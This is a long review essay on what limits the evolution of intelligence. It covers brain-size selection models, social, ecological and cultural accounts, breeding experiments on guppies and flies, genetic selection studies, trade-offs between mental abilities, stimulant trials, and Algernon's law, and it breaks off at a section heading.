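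Shared care has greatly weakened the link between slow development and slow reproduction. A human child takes nearly two decades to grow up, yet a woman can have several dependent children at once, and schools and paid carers now add to the help that relatives used to give. Helpers can feed a child, but they cannot make its brain mature sooner or take over part of a pregnancy. If Dunsworth and colleagues are right that the mother's metabolism limits pregnancy, that limit still applies.

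Surgery has made the greatest difference to childbirth. About one birth in five worldwide is now by caesarean section, and where the operation is safe, having a baby too large for the birth canal has little effect on how many more children the mother can have. Mitteroecker and colleagues used a model to predict that this would raise the rate of mismatch between babies and pelvises by 10 to 20%, for example from 3% to between 3.3 and 3.6%, over the decades in which the operation had been routine. Better diagnosis and changing diets would make such a small rise hard to detect. But the reasoning is sound, because selection stops acting against large heads once they no longer cause deaths. Whether heads and brains then grow depends on the other curve, $B(x)$, and therefore on whether more intelligent people have more children.

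## When greater intelligence raises reproduction and when it does not

Greater intelligence does not always lead to more offspring. *The social function of intellect* (Humphrey, 1976) illustrates this with a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly sent inspectors around America's scrapyards to find out which parts of the Model T never failed. They reported that the kingpins always had years of life left, so Ford ordered his factory to make them to a lower standard. We should expect natural selection to have a similar effect on brains. An animal that is cleverer than its life requires wastes energy on ability it doesn't use, so its slightly duller relatives should outbreed it.

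### Why apes seem cleverer than they need to be

Humphrey thought apes looked like an exception. They reason impressively in laboratories, but he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full reasoning ability on a practical problem. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, where they had plenty of food, few predators and little to do except eat, sleep and play.

Even the technical skills of apes require less reasoning than they appear to. Chimpanzees fish for termites by pushing probes into the mound. When the anthropologist Geza Teleki tried to learn this, he could not work out in advance which probe to use or where to put it, and had to copy an experienced chimpanzee. If apes can learn such skills by copying and by trial and error, good traditions can replace individual inventiveness.

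Humphrey proposed that the hard problems come from other members of the group. An ape that learns to open a termite mound can keep using the same method, but a rival changes its tactics in response. Dealing with a rival is more like chess, where a player has to consider several possible replies to each move. Rivals also belong to the same breeding population, so if the cleverer ones have more young, each generation faces cleverer rivals than the last. Humphrey called this an evolutionary ratchet.

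A simple model shows what such a ratchet would do to the selection optimum. Let $x$ be an animal's brain size and $\bar{x}$ the average in its group. Suppose that each unit of brain adds $a$ to the animal's reproduction through better foraging, and that each unit above the group's average adds $s$ through contests with rivals. The costs rise with the square of brain size:

$$w = ax + s(x - \bar{x}) - \tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$$

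Selection enlarges the brain until its size reaches $x^* = (a+s)/c$. By then everyone has the same brain size, so $x - \bar{x}$ is zero and nobody gains from the contests. The group would have the most offspring at a brain size of only $a/c$. If contests matter as much as foraging ($s = a$), brains end up twice that size, and their drawbacks cancel the entire gain from better foraging.

Rivalry can therefore make animals cleverer than their physical surroundings require, but there is still an optimum level of intelligence. Humphrey thought time would probably set the limit, because social arguments would eventually take too long to settle. An ape that socialises all morning has to gather food twice as fast in the afternoon, and one that socialises for three quarters of the day has to gather it four times as fast. He noted that chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania become much less sociable in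 years of poor harvest.

### Social, ecological and cultural accounts

Humphrey's idea predicts that species with more complex societies are more intelligent. He admitted that wolves and orangutans seemed not to fit, and that neither social complexity nor intelligence had an agreed measure. Later researchers mostly used group size for the first and brain size for the second. Dunbar and Shultz describe the relationship as remarkably robust in primates, although other mammals and birds don't show it. They also doubt that large groups are just a by-product of large brains, because group life has such serious drawbacks. Members compete for food, travel further and spend time on social bonds, and social stress can make females infertile.

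Dunbar and Shultz nonetheless reject the version of the social account in which brains evolved mainly for outwitting companions. That version does not explain why animals would stay in a group whose members exploit them. Hoofed mammals that gather on rich pasture have plenty of companions to exploit, yet they have not evolved large brains. Dunbar and Shultz prefer an explanation based on the demands of living in bonded groups, whose members have to coordinate and stay together. Their objection is weaker against Humphrey, who did explain why the groups exist. In his account, young apes learn from older ones where food is and how to get it, and quarrels are a drawback of living in the community that makes this learning possible.

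On the ecological account, the main benefit of a larger brain is more food. Fruit is harder to find than leaves because it ripens in different places at different times. In 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size but group size did not. Fruit eaters' brains were about 25% larger than those of leaf eaters of the same body weight. Dunbar and Shultz cite analyses of mammals in which the link between fruit eating and brain size disappears after allowing for group size. In 2023, Mark Grabowski and colleagues concluded that both diet and sociality matter. Andreas Wartel and colleagues showed in 2019 that such results often change with the choice of data and statistical method.

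Almost all this work leaves out reproduction, which is what $B(x)$ measures. Dunbar and Shultz know of only one study that directly tested whether better foraging decisions lead to more offspring. Stuart Altmann recorded what yearling baboons ate and compared it with the best diet available to them. The females whose diets came closest to it lived longer and had more young. The study included only six females, and Altmann measured their diet, not their intelligence.

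According to the cultural account, large brains increase reproduction because they let animals learn from one another. Primate species that learn more socially also tend to innovate and use tools more, as the work on G showed, but these abilities are concentrated in a few lineages. Dunbar and Shultz therefore doubt that culture can explain differences in brain size across all primates. Stone tools also stayed the same for very long periods while hominin skulls grew. Culture is more likely to explain brain size in apes and humans than in monkeys and lemurs.

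These accounts are compatible, because a group can protect its members from predators, teach them to find food and force them to deal with rivals at the same time. Correlations across species cannot separate these benefits or even show the direction of causation. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) points out that brains that grew for some other reason might have allowed species to live in larger groups or more variable habitats.

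### Modelling the growth of the human brain

McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, calls the slow growth of children's bodies puzzling because it keeps us smaller, more vulnerable and less productive for longer. He was commenting on *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018), which used a mathematical model instead of correlations.

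The model follows females who divide their energy between growing a brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain learns and stores skills, which help a female obtain energy when she meets a challenge. She may face the environment alone (an ecological challenge) or with a partner (a cooperative one), or compete against one other individual or, with a partner, against another pair. The modellers searched for the mix of challenges that best reproduced real adult brains and bodies. For *Homo sapiens* the best mix was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between pairs, with no one-on-one competition. For Neanderthals it was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative.

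Cooperation makes brains smaller in this model, because an individual can rely on her partner's skills and save energy. One-on-one competition starts an arms race, but it requires too much energy to produce stable brains and bodies of human size. A hard environment isn't enough either, because if a female can get nearly all the available food once she has mastered the basics, learning more gains her little. Brains reach human size only if learning continues to benefit individuals who are already skilled. Accumulated culture could have this effect, since there would always be more to learn, but the model doesn't include culture, only a curve for the returns to learning.

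The modellers chose the 60-30-10 split because it gives the right adult sizes, so those sizes are not independent evidence for it. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that the model has 26 parameters. Twelve come from measurements, and the modellers set five others by hand to make growth match human data. The model gets the length of childhood and adolescence mostly right but does worse on the fossil record. Simulated *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its final brain size far too early, and the simulated *Homo habilis* brain swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before reaching the right value.

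The test of Humphrey's idea is also incomplete. The model fixes the chance of survival, and every contest is over energy, so a cleverer female cannot escape a predator, find a better mate or rise in rank except by getting more food. Under these assumptions, social rivalry over food is not enough to produce a human brain, but the benefits the model leaves out may have been large.

In González-Forero's 2024 version, brains grow through a genetic correlation with ovarian follicles. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles add that, after counting indirect effects, larger brains raise reproduction early in the simulation but slightly lower it once brains approach modern size. If so, humans may be a little past the best brain size for reproduction. Brains in the simulation do not shrink back to that size because genes control how energy is divided between tissues, not brain size by itself.

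### Breeding cleverer fish and flies

Experimenters can breed animals for larger brains or better learning and measure the effect on reproduction. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported such an experiment on guppies, small fish that bear live young. In three separate sets of lines, they weighed the brains of breeding pairs and kept the offspring of parents with unusually large or small brains for their body size. After two generations, fish in the large-brained lines had brains about 9% larger than those of fish in the small-brained lines.

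The team then trained fish to find food by telling cards with two symbols from cards with four. Large-brained females did better than small-brained females. But the large-brained lines had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and produced 19% fewer offspring in their first brood. The expensive tissue hypothesis predicts this trade-off between brain and gut, although the comparison of 100 mammal species had not found it. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether one learning test was enough to show that large-brained fish were cleverer.

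Larger brains may also help guppies survive. In 2015 Kotrschal's group put large-brained and small-brained guppies from the selected lines into artificial streams with a predator, the pike cichlid. Large-brained females survived about 13% better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no clear difference to males. Multiplying relative offspring number by relative survival gives a large-brained female $0.81 \times 1.13 \approx 0.92$ times the reproduction of a small-brained one. She would need a survival advantage of about 23% to match the small-brained female. This estimate is rough because the figures come from separate experiments, but it shows how a more dangerous stream could favour the larger brain. In tanks without predators, large-brained guppies had lifespans 22% shorter than small-brained ones.

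Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies directly for learning. In each generation they let flies lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. A few hours later they offered both jellies without quinine, and bred from the eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly had been bitter therefore had more descendants. The experiment ran for 51 generations, and the populations had improved markedly by about the 15th. The flies learned faster, remembered for longer and did better with unfamiliar foods.

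In 2003 the same researchers reported that larvae from the improved populations competed less well when food was scarce. A later study with Joep Burger and colleagues found that the improved flies had lifespans 15% shorter than those of unselected flies. It also found that flies from populations bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young. However, the improved flies were only slightly less fertile late in life. Wild flies seldom die of old age, so a shorter potential lifespan might hardly affect how many offspring they have.

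Whether learning raises reproduction depends on the environment. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens bred flies for 30 generations under different conditions. The flies evolved to learn better when experience was a reliable guide and the better place to lay eggs kept changing. When the better place stayed the same, an inborn preference for it could be enough.

Both kinds of experiment show that populations carry genetic variation for better cognition which selection has not used up. We would expect such variation at a selection optimum but not at a physical limit. The guppy experiment doesn't show whether wild guppies are at their optimum, because it compared fish bred for large brains with fish bred for small ones. The fly experiments are more informative because they included unselected populations. Neither kind of experiment shows how far selection could improve cognition, since the gains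 were modest and the tests narrow.

### Arguments that intelligence undermines itself

Some authors think intelligence has drawbacks that better food or safer birth could not remove. *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (Miles, 2024) argues that natural intelligence has two hard ceilings. The lower one comes from group stability. Cleverer animals are better at cheating, and cheating breaks groups up, so clever species have to live in small groups. Wildebeest gather in tens of thousands, baboons in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees rarely in groups of more than a hundred. Miles concludes that, because advanced thought needs many people who share their work and knowledge, no species could reach it without a rare transition to language and a new way of holding large groups together.

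Miles picks species that fit a downward trend in group size, but among primates as a whole, larger brains go with larger groups. Cheating could still limit group size in apes without limiting intelligence, because a clever cheat can have more young than its companions even while it damages the group. Miles says that selection between individuals is usually stronger than selection between groups. Group stability would limit intelligence only if cleverer individuals lost more from the break-up of their group than they gained by cheating, and he gives no evidence that they do.

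The review *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (Arold 2020, revised 2021) starts from the fact that only one living species has built an advanced technological society. Arold defines human-like intelligence as the kind that makes such a society possible, which is much narrower than the general ability to learn and reason. Complicated adaptations do recur when they are useful, as wings did, and Arold argues that human-like intelligence could also have evolved in other lineages. The human brain is roughly an enlarged primate brain, and changes in the activity of a few genes can greatly increase the number of neurons. Other animals use tools, teach, communicate with symbols or live in complex societies. He infers that selection does not usually retain human-like intelligence because it is unfavourable under most conditions.

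Arold's evidence for the disadvantages of greater intelligence is mostly anecdotal. Capuchin monkeys are clever, but they spend a lot of time on unproductive social activity, and fights with other capuchins are their main cause of death. Long-tailed macaques on some Thai islands use stone tools to open shellfish so efficiently that they deplete the supply, which could eventually make the tools useless. Arold also suggests that complex brains are more prone to mental illness. He speculates that our ancestors escaped these problems because their brains grew quickly for other reasons and they lived at very low population densities.

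The psychologist Robert Sternberg, who reviewed the article, agreed that human intelligence can be harmful but doubted that this had stopped it from evolving in other species. He noted that people past reproductive age cause most environmental destruction, and that serious mental illness affects a fairly small part of the population. Arold replied that he did not claim to have fully identified the feedback, only that something seems to limit intelligence in other species.

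Even that is doubtful. A species may need several features at once, and Arold concedes that nobody can calculate how likely the combination is. If it needs five independent features that each occur in one lineage in a hundred, only one lineage in ten billion will have them all. The features are not independent, so the odds could be much better, but Arold needs to show that the odds are better for his argument to work. Technological society is also very recent. Some species had to be first, and a second would have had to develop such a society within the same few thousand years for us to see it now.

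In the macaque example, when tool users strip a beach of shellfish, every monkey on the island loses that food, including those that never learned to use tools. Selection within the population depends on differences between its members, so a loss they all share does not favour the duller ones. It could still wipe out the population. Intelligence can therefore help an individual reproduce while threatening its species' survival.

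In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) builds his argument on this difference. He distinguishes three kinds of value. Survival value is what a trait contributes to the persistence of a species, instrumental value is its usefulness for reaching various ends, and moral or intrinsic value is the worth something has independently of its consequences. Klotz accepts that general intelligence has great instrumental value and that it makes morally valuable things such as understanding possible, but he claims that nobody has established its survival value. He thinks this matters for the case for building artificial general intelligence, whose proponents often take the value of intelligence for granted.

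Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for billions. Klotz argues that past mass extinctions spared small animals with broad diets rather than clever ones. Larger-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction today, as the grey ceiling would lead us to expect. Humans have also created new threats to themselves, including nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Klotz thinks such dangers follow from general intelligence itself, since the abilities that solve problems can also cause catastrophes.

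Klotz's comparison of lifespans is unfair because it compares whole groups of related species with a single species. No species of horseshoe crab is 450 million years old. If we count lineages, ours is as old as theirs, since both go back to the first living things. Klotz acknowledges that survivorship bias affects his examples and that 300,000 years is too short a record to show that intelligence is harmful. His more modest conclusion, that the long-run survival value of intelligence is unproven, is reasonable but has little bearing on how intelligent a primate can become. Selection within a species favours individuals that leave more young now, even if their descendants eventually destroy themselves. Frequent self-destruction would make highly intelligent species rare without limiting how intelligent they could become while they lasted.

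### Did culture end selection?

Miles's upper ceiling applies after language appears. Once shared ideas hold large groups together, he says, human behaviour no longer expresses natural selection, so nothing can make us smarter. He concludes that intelligent beings elsewhere will also have an average IQ of around 100. IQ only measures rank within a population, so he must mean that they will be about as clever as we are.

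Natural selection can act on behaviour that culture shapes, provided that inherited differences go with differences in the number of surviving children. Culture can change which inherited differences go with having more surviving children. For instance, genetic variants that let adults digest milk spread quickly after some societies began to keep cattle.

We can also look for selection on genetic variants related to intelligence. Geneticists identify thousands of variants that are each weakly associated with years of schooling, and combine them into a polygenic score for each person. In 2017 Augustine Kong and colleagues calculated these scores for 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. The effect was stronger in women, and it remained when the researchers compared people with the same amount of schooling. The average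 score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade of birth.

At this rate, the average score would fall by a full standard deviation in about a thousand years, which is fast for evolution, though slow compared with social change. The score captures only some of the relevant variants, and Kong's team estimated that the whole genetic component could be declining two to three times as fast. In 2016, Jonathan Beauchamp estimated from an American sample that selection was reducing schooling by about a month and a half per generation. Schooling still rose by years over the same period because changes in society had a far larger effect.

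Ancient DNA covers a longer period. In a study first released in 2024, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues analysed DNA from 8,433 people who had lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years, and from 6,510 living people. They looked for variants whose frequency changed more steadily than migration and chance would explain, and found strong evidence of selection at 347 places in the genome. Combinations of variants that are today associated with higher intelligence test scores, more schooling and higher household income became more common. Selection appears to have favoured these combinations in these populations for thousands of years after language and farming began, the opposite of the recent trend in Iceland.

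This may not reflect a rise in intelligence. Nobody in the Bronze Age had a household income in the modern sense, and hardly anyone went to school. Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear which traits were adaptive in the past. A variant that helps people stay at school today may have spread because it affected health, temperament or the age at which people had children.

The scores are imprecise even for living people. Kong's score explained less than 4% of the differences in schooling among Icelanders, and it partly reflects effects that don't come directly from a person's own genes. Kong's group found in 2018 that variants parents carry but do not pass on still predict their children's education, with about 30% of the effect of those they do pass on, presumably because parents' genes affect the home they provide.

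Scores also predict less well in populations unlike the one they were built from. A larger score that James Lee and colleagues published in 2018 explained 11 to 13% of the differences in schooling among Americans of European ancestry, but only 1.6% among African Americans. A difference in average score between two populations therefore does not measure a difference in ability, and ancient people differ from the modern samples in environment as well as ancestry. Small biases can also add up across thousands of variants. In 2019 researchers showed that a widely accepted signal of selection on height in Europe came largely from such a bias in the original data.

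These problems weaken any claim about how clever people were 5,000 years ago much more than they weaken the case against Miles. His argument requires that genetic differences stopped affecting how many children people have. In twentieth-century Iceland, people whose genetic variants were associated with more schooling had fewer children, which contradicts his argument whatever the variants do. This result also does not support the idea that culture automatically selects for greater intelligence.

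## Whether gains in one mental ability are paid for in others

The fruit flies that Mery and Kawecki bred for better learning did worse as larvae when food was scarce. That harm was physical, but improving one mental ability might also weaken others. If a better memory made people worse at seeing patterns, or stronger concentration made them slower to notice danger, minds could stop improving even where food was plentiful and birth was safe.

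The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that trade-offs like these explain why we are not cleverer. Discussing drugs that people take to sharpen attention or memory, they asked why we have not already evolved such small chemical changes if they can improve a mind. They answered that too much of an ability can harm performance on the task it is meant for, and that improving one ability can harm another.

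### Knowing when to switch

Many tasks require people to decide how long to stick with one thing before switching to another. Someone who has a minute to name as many animals as possible might start with pets, which come to mind quickly at first and then more slowly. Switching to farm animals too early means missing some easy pets, but waiting too long leaves less time for the farm animals.

Let $F(t)$ be the total payoff after $t$ seconds on one goal, and $T$ the number of seconds it takes to switch to the next. If all the goals are alike, the payoff per second is

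$$R(t) = \frac{F(t)}{t+T}.$$

It peaks where its derivative is zero:

$$R'(t) = \frac{F'(t)(t+T) - F(t)}{(t+T)^2} = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad F'(t^*) = \frac{F(t^*)}{t^*+T}.$$

The person should switch goals when the current goal's reward per second has fallen to the average for the whole cycle, including the time lost in switching.

Hills and Hertwig's example uses $F(t) = 1 - e^{-0.6t}$ and $T = 5$. The condition becomes $e^{0.6t^*} = 4 + 0.6t^*$, so the best time is about 2.9 seconds.

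| Seconds on one goal | Share of its payoff collected | Payoff per second | Shortfall from the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.075 | 28% |
| 2.9 | 83% | 0.104 | none |
| 5 | 95% | 0.095 | 9% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.067 | 36% |

A person who persists for ten seconds collects almost all of each goal's payoff, but their payoff per second is about a third lower. As persistence increases, performance first rises and then falls.

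Suppose a drug makes everyone persist two seconds longer. A person who used to give up after one second gains 39%, while a person who was already at the optimum loses about 8%.

This is a good argument against the idea that more focus is always better, but we can learn little from it about how intelligent a mind could be. The curve shows how much a given mind can gain by adjusting its persistence. A mind that extracted the payoff from each goal twice as fast (1.2 instead of 0.6) would do best by switching goals after 1.9 seconds. Its curve would still be an upside-down U, but its peak payoff per second would be 25% higher than the slower mind's.

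### Do stimulants help only low scorers?

Hills and Hertwig thought that the effects of stimulant drugs fit this pattern. In 2005 Delia Randall and colleagues reported that modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved performance only among students with lower IQs. In a 2009 study by Martha Farah and colleagues, amphetamine raised the scores of weak performers on a word-association puzzle and lowered those of strong performers.

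Neither study is strong evidence. Randall's team reanalysed data from 89 students, and even the "lower" group had an average IQ of about 106. Farah's study had 16 participants. Sorting people by their scores on placebo can also mislead, because some of the low scorers were just having a bad day and would have done better on a second placebo test.

Later trials agree only in part. In 2013 Irena Ilieva and colleagues gave 46 healthy young adults mixed amphetamine salts and a placebo on different days and compared their results on 13 measures. The drug did not improve performance overall. It seemed to help weaker participants with word recall, finding hidden figures and a reasoning test, but most measures showed no such pattern. The participants still believed the drug had helped them. When Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled the trials on healthy adults in 2020, they found an average gain of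 0.21 standard deviations from methylphenidate (Ritalin), 0.12 from modafinil and none from amphetamine.

The trial that best fits Hills and Hertwig's argument was published by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues in 2023. They gave 40 people a puzzle about packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. On stimulants, people worked for longer and moved more items, but their moves were worse. Those who had done better than average on placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate, and vice versa. Bad days on placebo could explain why low scorers scored closer to the average on the drug, but not why they scored above it. Still, this was one small trial of one kind of puzzle. On average, existing stimulants do little for healthy people, and they sometimes, but not reliably, do more for low scorers.

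### When two abilities share a resource

Hills and Hertwig base their argument about harm to other abilities on diminishing returns. Suppose abilities A and B draw on the same limited supply of brain tissue. If A gets a share $x$, performance is $\sqrt{x}$ on A and $\sqrt{1-x}$ on B, so each extra bit of tissue helps less than the last. If both abilities matter equally, the best split is half and half. Moving to 70% for A raises performance on A by 0.13 and lowers it on B by 0.16. Hills and Hertwig hold that any trait that has settled at an evolutionary optimum must show this asymmetry between gain and loss, since otherwise selection would still be increasing it.

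That is right, but it follows from the definition of a selection optimum and would be equally true if B were resistance to famine instead of a mental ability. The example also assumes a fixed supply. If the supply grows by a fifth, A can have its larger share without reducing B's. The supply was not fixed over hominin evolution, since brains roughly tripled in size.

The case for trade-offs between mental abilities depends on examples. The best known is Solomon Shereshevsky. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied his memory for many years and found no clear limits to it. Shereshevsky complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because every change of expression made a face look different to him. Hills and Hertwig suggest that remembering everything makes it harder to generalise. They may be right about Shereshevsky, but he was one man with several unusual mental traits, and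 nobody can say which caused which.

Savants are poor evidence of a trade-off between mental abilities, because the word means people who combine a spectacular skill with serious difficulties elsewhere. We call a person with the same skill and no difficulties a very good musician or calculator, so a list of savants will show a trade-off whether or not one exists. Experiments on healthy volunteers avoid this problem. Allan Snyder's group used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in part of the volunteers' left temporal lobe, and 10 out of 12 became better at guessing how many dots were on a screen. This suggests that ordinary processing can make some information unavailable to us. But guessing numbers of dots is very different from savant calculation, and the volunteers did not become more intelligent generally.

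Hills and Hertwig also mention people with a large working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds. In 2001 Andrew Conway and colleagues asked people to repeat the words they heard in one ear and ignore what they heard in the other, which included their own name. Only 20% of people with a large working memory noticed the name, compared with 65% of those with a small one. Missing it was a success in this task, but could be a cost in situations where unexpected sounds matter, such as hearing someone call your name at a party or a leopard approach in a forest.

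Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, goes further and claims that any program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He argues that because the world is vast and brains are tiny, a program small enough to fit in a brain has to discard nearly all information about the world, and it works only where the discarded information doesn't matter. For example, a program for reading facial expressions is no use for predicting how a stone will fall.

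On this view, evolution made us clever by bundling many such narrow programs, which Tooby calls idiot savants. With each added program, the mind also has to know when to use it and how to combine its output with the others', which creates new difficulties. He recalls being stuck halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, with one program making him terrified of falling and another driving him to climb to safety. But he also says that a larger bundle has fewer blind spots, though some always remain. He thinks that evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible programs, and that there is no limit to how strange other intelligences could be. A mind with ten times as many programs as ours could satisfy the iron law and still outperform us at everything we do.

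In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a proof that no search method beats any other when performance is averaged over every conceivable problem. But most conceivable problems have no structure, and no animal ever meets them. In a world with regularities, one method can beat another on every problem that comes up.

Tooby, writing about thinking machines, used his law to argue that nobody would reach general intelligence just by adding more neurons or transistors. The progress of large language models since then counts against that claim. Researchers have trained them by much the same general method at larger and larger scales, and the models have improved at translation, programming and mathematics together. The milder version of his law has not been refuted, because the models may well contain many specialised programs and still fail unexpectedly at some tasks.

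### Why clever people are usually good at other things too

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which is why psychologists find a g factor. If trade-offs explained most of the differences between people, those who were good at one task would tend to be bad at others. The correlations between tasks get somewhat weaker among high scorers, as a 2017 meta-analysis by Diego Blum and Heinz Holling confirmed, but they do not turn negative.

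Intelligence also shows no trade-off with the rest of the body where one would be expected. The physicist Stephen Hsu proposed raising intelligence by editing large numbers of genetic variants. In criticising him, the biologist PZ Myers suggested that breeding people for intelligence would be like choosing every part of a car for speed, which would leave it uncomfortable, unreliable and unsafe. Slate Star Codex's *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor*, a blog post its writer labels as speculation, replies that if this were so, people with high IQs would be sickly, and they are not. They are taller on average and have less heart disease, fewer strokes and less diabetes. In a study of 1.2 million Swedes they were physically fitter. A person with an IQ of 115 is about 20% more likely to reach the age of 76 than a person with an IQ of 100.

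Larger studies support the claim about health. In 2017 Catherine Calvin and colleagues published results for 65,765 people born in Scotland in 1936, nearly all of whom had taken the same intelligence test at age 11. For each additional 15 points of IQ, the risk of dying by age 79 was 25% lower for coronary heart disease, 24% lower for stroke and 28% lower for respiratory disease. People with high IQs are healthier on most measures, though they are more often short-sighted and seem to have more allergies.

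Part of the link between intelligence and lifespan must come from what people do with their intelligence, such as giving up smoking or getting a safer job. Slate Star Codex cites a twin study in which genes accounted for 95% of the link, and concludes that the same genes promote both. The study doesn't show this, because a genetic variant that makes someone cleverer, and therefore less likely to smoke, would also count as a genetic link.

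Even a purely biological correlation would not rule out trade-offs. In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained why with an example about houses and cars. Suppose that one family has £100 a week and spends £60 on its house and £40 on its car, while another has £50 and spends £20 on its house and £30 on its car. The richer family has both the better house and the better car. In a town of families like these, good houses would go with good cars, even though no family could spend more on one without spending less on the other or finding more money.

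People may differ in the same way. Some had better nutrition as children, or carry fewer harmful mutations, and so have more resources for every trait. If these differences are larger than the differences in how people divide those resources, mental abilities and health will all correlate positively despite trade-offs within each person. We can infer from the correlations that most people are some way short of the best that a human body can do, but not what would happen to someone who had already fixed every fault and wanted to go further.

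Hardly anyone in these studies is far enough above average to show whether very high intelligence has costs. By rank, about 90 of the 65,765 Scots should have had IQs above 145, and about two above 160. Slate Star Codex concedes that the costs of intelligence might compound beyond the range we can observe, and imagines ten genes that each protect the heart but could each serve intelligence instead. Switching one would hardly matter, but switching all ten might be fatal. If each switch doubled a 0.1% risk of heart failure, the risk would be 0.4% after two switches, which would be hard to notice in a survey, and 51% after nine.

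The writer knows of no reason to think that genes work like this, and there is no evidence against it either. The correlations count heavily against Myers's picture of ordinary human differences. An IQ of 130 does not usually come with a weak heart. But the correlations leave open whether the same holds for the equivalent of an IQ of 250, because there are no data that far out to show whether the trend continues in a straight line or suddenly drops.

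### If it is an improvement, why have we not already evolved it?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, had already proposed Hills and Hertwig's question as a test for any enhancement, which they called the evolutionary optimality challenge. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) revised the test and its examples. To apply it, we treat evolution as a great engineer and look for places where the comparison fails. If we can explain why a real improvement would not have evolved, we have less reason to expect a hidden drawback, but otherwise we should be careful.

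They think that a satisfactory explanation will usually be one of three kinds.

A trade-off that suited our ancestors may not suit us, because conditions have changed. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of mental focus. On the savannah, watching the surroundings mattered more than concentrating on one task for hours. An office worker has the opposite priorities, so a drug or a genetic change that shifted the balance towards focus could now be an improvement. In the persistence model, if switching takes 20 seconds instead of 5, the best time to spend on one goal rises from 2.9 to 4.6 seconds, so a mind tuned to the old conditions will give up too soon.

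They are more cautious about drugs that reduce the need for sleep. One function of sleep is to save energy, which matters less now that food is cheap, but sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly. If those functions explain why we sleep as much as we do, cheap food does not reduce how much sleep we need.

Selection favours traits that leave the most descendants, but people also value other things. In twentieth-century Iceland, genetic variants associated with more schooling were also associated with fewer children, but many parents would still want their children to have those variants. Bostrom and colleagues apply this to a pill that improves long-term memory. If we say that we value memory more than selection does, we should also be able to name the effect that would have reduced reproduction, and decide whether we can live with it. They mention the "Doogie" mice, which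 geneticists engineered to have better memories but which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain, a side effect most people would want to know about before taking the pill.

**Changes that evolution could not reach.** Evolution cannot make a silicon chip, even if one would be useful in a brain. Bostrom and colleagues add the condition that evolution must also be unable to get the same *effect* by other means. Their own example only partly meets this condition. If a chip only did what more neurons could have done, we would still have to explain why we did not evolve the neurons.

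Evolution can also get stuck. When every small change to a brain makes it worse, selection will keep it as it is, even if five changes together would make it much better. An engineer can make all five at once. And sometimes evolution has simply not had enough time. A mutation that raises its carriers' reproduction by 0.1% needs about

$$\frac{\ln 9{,}999}{0.001} \approx 9{,}200$$

generations to spread from one copy in 10,000 to half of all copies. At 25 years per generation, this is 230,000 years, most of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Useful variants that appeared after our species did could easily still be rare.

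Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the test assumes evolution is better at optimising than it is. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution only leads to too many false alarms, and that an enhancement that still passes is a safer bet. This is a good defence of the test as a guide for cautious doctors, but not as support for the narrow-band claim, where a false alarm is the mistake to worry about. Failing to think of an explanation for why evolution has not already made an enhancement is weak evidence that none exists, and any explanation that does exist describes a better mind that selection did not produce.

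### Algernon's law

Bostrom and Sandberg allow several answers to their question, but Yudkowsky (1996) predicts one in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence does not last. If one simple mutation could make people much cleverer without reducing their reproduction, it would probably have occurred many times among our ancestors, and it would have spread.

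Yudkowsky expected the drawbacks of improving one mental ability to be largely losses in others. He imagined surgeons stimulating a child's brain so that one module, a set of neurons that handles a particular kind of information, took over neurons from neighbouring modules. The child would become brilliant at one kind of problem and impaired at others. He suspected that such a person would lose more than they gained, much as Hills and Hertwig later argued, but thought that humanity might still benefit from having a few people who could solve problems that nobody else could. He had no experimental evidence for any of this, and an ethics committee would not approve his plan to experiment on chimpanzees and then on children.

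He did not regard the law as absolute. He compared it to Murphy's law and said that people could get around it, but not by accident. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who used the law to explain why most supplements do so little for intelligence, treats its qualifying words as exceptions. The law does not rule out improvements that are minor or complicated, or drugs with a drawback that we no longer mind, such as burning more calories. Correcting an iodine or iron deficiency can raise IQ by several points without contradicting the law, since no mutation can supply an element that is missing from the diet.

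Critics of Branwen's version of Algernon's law have objected that evolution often gets stuck, because a mutation that is useful alongside one set of genes can be harmful alongside another. He accepts this, but replies that an improvement which needs several coordinated changes is not a simple one. The law therefore covers only simple changes. It gives us good reason to doubt a pill that is said to add 40 IQ points, but no reason to think that a gain of that size is impossible. A person who had far more of the thousands of favourable genetic variants than anybody alive would not owe their intelligence to any simple change, so the law would not apply to them.

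## What a primate of extreme intelligence would take, and what selection would do to it

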